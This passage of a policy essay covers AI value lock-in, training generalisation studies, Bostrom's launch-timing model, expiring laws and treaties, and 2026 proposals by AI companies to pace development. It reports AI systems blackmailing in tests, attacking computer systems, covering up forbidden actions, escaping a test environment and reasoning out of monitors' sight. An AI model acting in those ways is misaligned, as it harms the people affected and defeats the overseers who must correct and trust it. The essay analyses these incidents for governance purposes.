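Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a set of examples that was one twenty-eighth the size and less similar to the test. In these examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour. Training on the near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides a fault without removing it.

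They also trained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents describing Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

These results show that training can produce values that carry over to very different situations. But the values may also depend on how the AI is named or addressed, which would make it an unreliable guardian of a constitution. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what Claude believed or what "you" believed.

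*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less favourable. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey cites incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions as reasons for more work on the problem.

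The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods and found that most of the obvious ones carried over badly, though a few carried over well. They measured this with a fixed set of tests on models that are now several generations old. Customers use newer models in far more situations than any test covers, so failures can remain common even if the methods have improved. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations where Claude would do serious harm.

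### Whether trained values survive more training

Values that carry over to new situations might still disappear when developers train the model again. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, on four versions of a small model. Three of these had already been trained on documents about the constitution. The benefits of that earlier training survived, and the model's behaviour kept improving.

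However, the later training was meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the values they already had. A test of permanence would have to reward a model for behavior that conflicted with its values, and see how much of that training the values could withstand. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encouraged cheating.

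Other experiments suggest that later training on a small amount of material can undo a model's good values. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. In some cases, even harmless-looking material, such as facts about a person's life, had this effect. A developer could change a system's values by accident while teaching it something else.

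Repairs can also be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would correct ten common faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and they also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

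Whoever holds a model's weights can change its values fairly easily, which helps with correcting mistakes but makes it hard to protect a constitution from later editors. At present, a model's values stay the same mainly because someone keeps running the same copy. Finnveden and colleagues' plan to consult a stored original relies on this, but if training never gave the original the right values, the stored copy will have the wrong ones too.

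### Deliberate and accidental permanence

Unreliable training is today an obstacle for anyone who wants permanent power. A dictator with an AI-run police force would need to know that it would obey in a kind of crisis it had never faced. Passing a loyalty test wouldn't prove this, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training can improve a test score and little else. The system's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

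This protection may not last, because companies are working hard to remove it. Safe AI requires training that carries over to new situations and tools that reveal what a model is really doing. The same methods would let a ruler build loyal AI officials and check their loyalty. If AI agents can now improve some of these methods faster than human researchers, the protection could disappear before any laws replace it. Alignment research is still worth doing, because without it nobody could rely on powerful AI.

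A fault in an AI system can become permanent by accident, even if training is unreliable, when people fail to notice it until they depend on the system. Claude's blackmail problem, which nobody intended, began as a fault of this kind. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the bad behaviour, which appeared when the model could act for itself.

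Anthropic found that fault in testing and had largely corrected it, as far as its tests could show, by Claude Opus 4.5. The correction was easy because no court or army depended on Claude 4 staying as it was. Suppose a country's benefits offices had used one system for ten years, and it slightly undervalued the interests of people who wrote poorly. Case law, staff training and other software would by then depend on its decisions. Officials might not see a fault, especially if they had learned from the same system what a fair decision looked like. The feedback loop would then matter because it weakened people's ability to notice errors in AI, even if it never brought everyone to the same opinion.

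Faults might also pass from one AI system to the next. In Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient method, Claude wrote the dilemmas and the first answers, then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that last rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19 per cent of runs instead of about 1 per cent. Claude's reading of the constitution thus strongly influenced what the trained model learned. If that reading were slightly wrong, and each generation taught the next, the error could return as apparent confirmation, much as the woman's suspicion about the well did. Developers can stop this by going back to the original text and having people check the answers, provided they still take the time.

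When companies replace their models every few months, no single set of values stays in use for long, and each replacement is a chance to correct mistakes. This makes accidental lock-in less likely, as long as customers can switch to the new model without rebuilding everything around it. But rapid replacement also leaves less time to find a fault before the next model learns from the last. AI systems that do research can speed up the search for remedies, but Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed. Automated repair may therefore leave the least familiar faults in place, and an institution that came to depend on the system would inherit them.

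## Developing fast and committing late

Separation would keep a society's major arrangements easy to correct until people know enough to choose well, just as frequent replacement keeps AI models easy to correct. The best argument for it is that slow development and early commitment both do harm. People die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. AI should also teach people much of what they need to know to decide on AI rights or the ownership of space, so a legislature that waited ten years could choose with far better evidence. The economic models of pilots and staged releases support this approach as long as people can still stop a trial. Even people who think AI's risks are large can defend separation, as long as they believe that society can take the benefits without making the irreversible decisions at the same time.

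### How much risk a longer life is worth

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, makes the most detailed case for speed. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it is not a safe choice for them.

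The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The limit depends on how much longer people would live. If success gave them 60 years instead of 40, it would fall to 33 per cent.

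This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while a fortieth of the people still alive die each year before the launch. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

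| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

In the 10 per cent case, people should launch once the risk falls to 19 per cent. At that point, another year of research would save about 2 per cent of people from dying in the launch, but about 2 per cent would die during that year who would have survived an immediate launch and benefited from it. Long delays make sense only when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting and very fast research soon removes most of it.

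The best launch date depends somewhat on what people value. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the delay in the 10 per cent case rises to 11.3 years. If they expect life after AGI to be much better as well as longer, they should usually launch sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with the work, rather than studying weaker systems. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. The length of the pause should depend on safety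 tests, so that developers launch early if a system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. He presents this as one perspective among several, but this choice largely determines the answer. He showed in 2003 that if possible future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

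The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation also misrepresents people who are alive now, because it counts their years of life and the quality of those years but leaves out most of what they want, such as for humanity to continue after them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because the old care about the young and the young about the old. This doesn't cover concern for people not yet born. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Consent matters all the more because, as Bostrom shows, people's interests conflict. Someone who is old or ill gains more from an early launch than someone who is young and healthy.

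Häggström also complains that readers will take the paper as support for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

The calculation also overestimates deaths during a short wait. A death rate of one in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. At that lower rate, the best delay in the 10 per cent case would be 20 years instead of 9.4. The true figure is between the two, because more of the people alive today would die each year as they aged.

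Bostrom's model omits the outcome that matters most for lock-in, a bad future that people survive. In the model, a launch either kills people or succeeds, so nobody lives for 1,400 years under a government they can't remove. If a year under such a government were as bad as a free year is good, a launch that killed nobody would be worthwhile only if the chance of permanent tyranny were below about 49 per cent. That is still a high limit, but it is half the limit for extinction, because people who live longer would also spend longer under a bad government.

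### Laws that expire

Bostrom's pause delays the deployment of AGI, while MacAskill's proposals, in his Forethought essay on improving the future, would delay permanent decisions even after deployment. He wants major new laws and institutions to end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Madison disagreed, partly because he feared the disorder that might follow each time a government expired.

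Twenty years may be far too long for a law to run before it comes up for renewal if AI speeds up technology. At ten times the normal pace, those 20 years would bring 200 years' worth of change, as if a law passed in 1825 had first come up for renewal in 2025, after the arrival of railways, nuclear weapons and the internet.

MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. For example, it might expire once the world's AI systems had done as much computing as they would do in 20 years at the present rate. The computing power available for running AI models has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. If the rate of computing grew that fast, the law would last a little over three years.

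But legislators would then have three years to do what they had expected to do in 20, and voters would have little experience of the law to judge it by. If computing grew faster still, the renewals would come closer together until nobody could consider them properly. A better rule might be for a certain amount of computation to trigger a review, and for the law itself to expire on a fixed date. Either way, somebody independent would have to measure the computing, because the companies and governments that own the data centres might have reasons to misreport it.

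The effect of an expiry clause also depends on what the law governs. When a tax law lapses, people stop paying the tax, but when a treaty on sharing control of AGI lapses, the data centres stay where they are, and the country that hosts them may gain. An expiry clause in such a treaty therefore protects the other members only if it specifies who controls the system while they negotiate the next agreement.

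### Postponing claims in space

Space may be the easiest place to commit late, because nobody yet owns a star system. MacAskill suggests that states could ban certain claims or require international approval for them. The restrictions could be temporary, or take effect only once an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new space law could also include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone could own anything beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little opposition now, because governments consider rapid settlement so unlikely.

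Claims within the solar system are more urgent. The Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a little of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, turning a technological lead of a few years into a permanent material advantage.

Antarctica shows that states can postpone territorial claims for a long time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which is still in force, froze the claims of seven countries and barred new ones. But the continent is so cold and remote that few countries have had much to gain by breaking the treaty. In space, AI-run mining and manufacturing could make the resources there valuable before states have agreed on how to share them.

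### Intelsat's temporary agreement

MacAskill's main example of a temporary arrangement that was actually replaced is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it began. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in satellite technology and wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union. Its allies wanted a say in the system but could not yet build their own. The United States and its allies signed an interim agreement that gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the network. In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

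It kept the promise. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, the year talks on the permanent agreement began. The agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and provided a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Competition later reduced Intelsat's importance, and its members privatised it in 2001.

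This is good evidence that a leading power will sometimes give up control on schedule. But the United States made the most important technical choice while it was still in control. AT&T, an American company, had planned a network of satellites in medium orbits that would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted satellites in a higher orbit that could also cover the developing world, and it got them. The government was willing to give up influence later because it expected to need less once it had made these early decisions. Under the permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, the organisation's main purpose was to continue the existing system "on a definitive basis". An interim government of AGI could likewise hand over power on time after choosing the values that its AI systems would carry forward.

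Both sides also expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would get better terms by waiting, and the United States had no prospect of dominating the field forever. A lead in AGI might instead grow over time, as it could during an intelligence explosion. The leader would then have less reason to accept an expiry date, and the followers would be in a weaker position when it arrived. The temporary agreement also lasted eight and a half years. If change came at ten times the normal pace, that period would contain 85 years' worth of it.

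### Most of the benefits without AGI

Another way to keep options open is to develop some kinds of AI quickly without building AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for this in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would forbid systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. People could build systems with one or two of these features, though those with two would need careful management. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is highly capable but narrow, so it would be allowed. A general system could answer scientists' questions as long as people made the important decisions.

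Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by not building AGI now. He says medicine already has plenty of human researchers, and better tools would make them more productive. He accepts that cures for all diseases would take longer, and that this is a real loss. But he argues that people can always build AGI later, when they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit.

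How much people would lose depends on the length of the delay. About 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a one-year delay would leave almost everyone alive to benefit. Over 30 years at the current rate, nearly two billion people would die. AGI would not have saved all of them, since new treatments would still need trials and hospitals, but narrower tools might save far fewer than AGI would.

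This plan would remove some dangers of lock-in and leave others. Without AI that can replace people in general, rulers would still need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. But the plan would not rule out narrow tools, such as the facial recognition that seems to have helped Chinese police suppress unrest. Aguirre also wants strict limits on releasing powerful tools to the public, which would leave those tools with a few companies and governments. He suggests publicly owned AI and personal AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first, but people would have to set these up separately.

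Choosing narrower tools also gives up much of the expected benefit of separation, because it allows fast progress in some kinds of AI while stopping progress towards the kind that could do the most. This choice may be wiser than building AGI, but it doesn't show that people can build AGI fast and keep their options open.

### Who enforces a deferral

A deferral works only if someone can stop those who break it. For space claims, inspectors could do much of the enforcement with ordinary technology, because few countries and companies can launch large rockets and launches are easy to see. Enforcement would be much harder once AI-run factories in space could build their own spacecraft. The enforcers might then have to monitor the whole solar system and be able to destroy any craft trying to leave. A power with that ability could also keep everyone else out of space permanently, so enforcing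 the deferral would create a means of lock-in.

The same problem arises with AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's draft of a treaty modelled on Intelsat, under which a coalition of mostly democratic countries would build AGI together. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. It would protect the members from one another in two ways:

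- The leaders of all nine founding countries would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres.
- The project would encrypt the AI's weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

These protections don't need AGI to enforce them, which is a great advantage. But half the computing power would be in the United States, which would also have a majority of the votes on ordinary matters. If the United States seized the data centres on its territory after a model was running, its partners would have to use their switches before it could disable them. The earlier Intelsat study left open whether members could enforce their agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. MacAskill describes the draft as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

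Separation can still work even though it needs enforcement, but the inspectors, switches and shared controls have to be in place before anyone has the capabilities to overcome them. This is also a reason to doubt that developers can safely rush to AGI and arrange the safeguards during the pause. States took almost nine years to replace Intelsat's interim agreement, while the pause Bostrom recommends may last only months.

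### Who holds AGI during the pause

Developers can use AGI during a pause before full deployment, which is partly why Bostrom expects rapid safety progress in this period. The same system could help them improve their next model, plan a political campaign or break into a rival's computers. Companies already get a good deal of use from AI internally. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September and was speeding up the development of the next model.

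Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because this kind of pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead. A company six months ahead has six months for safety work. A five-year lead would allow more, but nobody could challenge the company during that time, so the longer the lead, the more dangerous it is for everyone else to rely on the developer's restraint.

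The choice of who commands AGI can't wait until the pause ends, because an AGI doing safety research is already following somebody's instructions. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that several democratic countries could run the first AGI project under an explicitly temporary arrangement. This would make the choice provisional, but the countries would still have to make it at the start.

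If a single group has AGI and nobody outside can stop it, this objection defeats separation. Other people's options stay open only as long as the group allows, and an expiry date is just a promise. The group might keep it, but a society that depends on this has already lost the ability to decide for itself. If several groups have comparable systems, or outsiders can shut the leader down, separation can still work. Its defenders therefore need to spread power before AGI arrives, and a race to build it first makes that harder.

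### Temporary powers that people renew

Expiry dates can also fail without anyone breaking the law. When Congress expanded US surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks, it set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. In Egypt, the state of emergency declared after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 lasted until 2012 because parliament kept renewing it.

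Members of Congress could vote against renewal without fear of arrest, and two of the provisions eventually expired. But the president who used Egypt's emergency powers also controlled its parliament, and those powers helped him suppress the opposition that might have ended them. A ruler with AGI could similarly use each term to make the next renewal more certain, which is how MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity would work.

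This makes expiry clauses unreliable but not useless. They make renewal a public decision that opponents can try to defeat, whereas opponents of a permanent law have to assemble a majority to repeal it. This works only if the people who vote on renewal don't owe their positions to whoever holds the power. It would also help if the holder lost something, such as access to the data centres, when the power lapsed.

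### What AI companies are committing to

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of the company's employees think humanity will hand over authority and in many cases should. Mills also cited past interviews in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, although he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently spoken in favour of human control.

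Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI must remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

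The distinction between completing a task and governing is clear when AI drives a car but much less clear when it does the work of a public office. Deciding one claim for disability benefits is a task, but if AI decides all of them and officials no longer know enough to overrule it, AI is running part of the government even though nobody voted for that. Companies can all reject handing government over to AI in principle while selling systems that do this one task at a time.

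Some people in the industry seem to expect humans to hand over control to AI. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture later published as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he urged his audience to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no alternative. These accounts don't show how common the view is. If it is common, it could help bring about a handover, because people who consider one inevitable have little reason to build a way to reverse it.

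The companies' written commitments point in the other direction. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. It also says Anthropic wants to avoid, wherever possible, giving AI irrevocable power over high-stakes matters now. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models also forbade them to adopt evading shutdown as a goal.

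This is separation in practice, since the companies are developing AI as fast as they can while trying to keep their systems correctable. But each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them. The rules also restrain the AI much more than the people who command it. Voters and other countries can't shut a model down unless they have their own means of doing so.

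## Slowing development, and what delay could lock in

If people can't develop AI quickly and also keep their options open, they could develop it more slowly. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on improving the future, recommends slowing the intelligence explosion because this would postpone many dangerous moments at once. A legislature might settle who commands AI-run armies before anyone has one if it had five years to prepare, but probably not if it had only five months.

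### Ways to slow an intelligence explosion

One way to slow development is for a single country to get well ahead and then use up its lead. MacAskill thinks the United States could do this without any agreement if it invested heavily, protected its model weights from theft, attracted Chinese researchers and kept advanced chips out of China. It could then slow down at the most dangerous stage and still be in front. It could also keep people involved in AI research, so that progress went no faster than they could follow, and choose not to pool its companies' chips. He estimates that pooling them would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power.

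China might even accept an American lead, but the United States would have to credibly promise to share power and wealth afterwards and to respect China's sovereignty, and China would need to check compliance by tracking chips or researchers. MacAskill admits that this is a lot to ask.

A single multilateral project would slow development by removing competitors. MacAskill considers a joint project with China politically infeasible now, but he notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars. A project without China might still gain a strong lead, and outsiders might find its promises more believable than a single country's.

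Safety rules could slow development as a side effect. Governments could require tests of any AI system that companies use to develop further AI. They could also give AI systems a right to payment for their work, which would make automated research more expensive. If only one country adopted such rules, it would fall behind. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell whether a data centre was running AI research or something else.

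Limits on physical industry would be easier to enforce, because chip factories and power stations are large and take years to build. Countries could agree to cap how many they build each year. But if better software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, a limit on new chips would come too late, since companies could run the software on the chips they already have. Such limits would help most if research turns out to depend heavily on large experiments.

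### Whether rivals would keep their promises

MacAskill's main reason for doubt is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries agree to go slowly, and each then chooses whether to keep the agreement or race. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping the agreement.

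The result can change if the two countries choose repeatedly. Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, which makes ten rounds on average, and that if either country cheats, both race from then on. A country that keeps its promise can expect a total of 30. One that cheats at the start gets 5 in that round and about 9 over the remaining rounds, for a total of about 14.

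MacAskill thinks the United States and China are in the repeated version because each would soon discover through spying that the other had sped up. He also thinks both governments would want to go slowly if they understood what was coming. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power, and such people have little reason to gamble on a new world order.

However, a cheater might win for good before its rival noticed. If permanent victory is worth 100 in this example, cheating is the better choice once it has more than about an 18 per cent chance of bringing victory. That chance depends on how long the cheater can stay hidden, because a secret project's lead would keep growing while its rival went slowly. How well a treaty works therefore depends largely on how quickly inspectors would notice a breach. This is also a reason to agree early, before a short sprint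 could decide the outcome.

### The companies' proposals

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of competing AI companies began to propose slowing development. In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

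Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian states. Some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

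Others wanted to limit how intelligent AI becomes. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes this as an emerging idea at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in early October. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

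Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as unsure about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Because this small change accompanied a large change in ability, a perplexity limit set slightly too low could allow a very different kind of system.

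On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea as company policy. They proposed that limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities should loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The pause had hurt the company competitively, which they gave as a reason for shared rules.

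They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if the safeguards have to meet a fixed standard, but the companies have not yet agreed on one.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and offered to collaborate, but warned that companies could easily game the measure. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture and which he thinks may be more dangerous. He wants outside evaluators included in any system of limits. Pachocki held to his position in an interview published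 on 7 December, telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", as The Rupture Brief reports.

### How much the proposals would slow AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day as Altman and Brockman's essay, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the limit would last 60 to 90 days.

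For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

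Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's case for speed, thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei himself wants. Six waits of 90 days would add up to almost 18 months, but even that overstates the delay, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

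Another approach is to limit the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define this work so that companies can't evade the limit by relabelling it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their remaining chips for safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows that a company can at least report the relevant figures: how it divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Outside evaluators would then monitor figures like these.

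Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and its follower's is 50. A rule that lets each of them double once a year would keep the leader twice as capable indefinitely, while a ceiling of 120 would let the follower catch up. A common ceiling is better than a common speed limit at preventing one company from pulling away, provided that smaller companies are free to reach it. Anthropic's 14-day wait also favours followers, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier.

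The thresholds in OpenAI's plan depend on whether people can monitor AI, which protects against AI systems that pursue their own aims but much less against the people who control them. A company could pass every threshold with a model that obeyed one person, as long as its staff understood the model's behaviour. Slower progress would give legislatures time to prohibit that, but they would still have to pass the laws. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain intends to promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of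 large economies. An agreement on human control is a necessary start, but it also has to specify who may exercise that control.

### How enforcing a halt could create a lasting authority

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms. They propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

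*Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. It gave falling costs as one reason. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number threefold each year, roughly the recent rate, it would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes, not just large data centres.

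This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research on algorithms. If the ban reduced the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, training the same model would still take about 16,000 chips after ten years, and inspectors could keep watching large buildings. But research on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data centre, so a government enforcing the ban might have to monitor what computer scientists write and say to one another. Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus of this kind could move the future toward totalitarianism.

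Supporters of a ban can answer that the authorities would mostly track machines. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and the book suggests letting people keep about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency has monitored nuclear material since the late 1950s without becoming a world government. But it has failed to stop some countries from building nuclear bombs, and a single failure to prevent superintelligence might do far more harm.

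The argument that AI could make an institution permanent relies on AGI to store the founders' values and enforce them loyally. An authority that prevented AGI altogether would have to rely on human inspectors, who retire, take bribes and change their minds, so it would be about as fragile as past regimes. The exception is an authority that kept AGI for itself while denying it to everyone else. Bostrom mentions the related danger that governments might exempt national security from a pause. AI work would then move from civilian companies to the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

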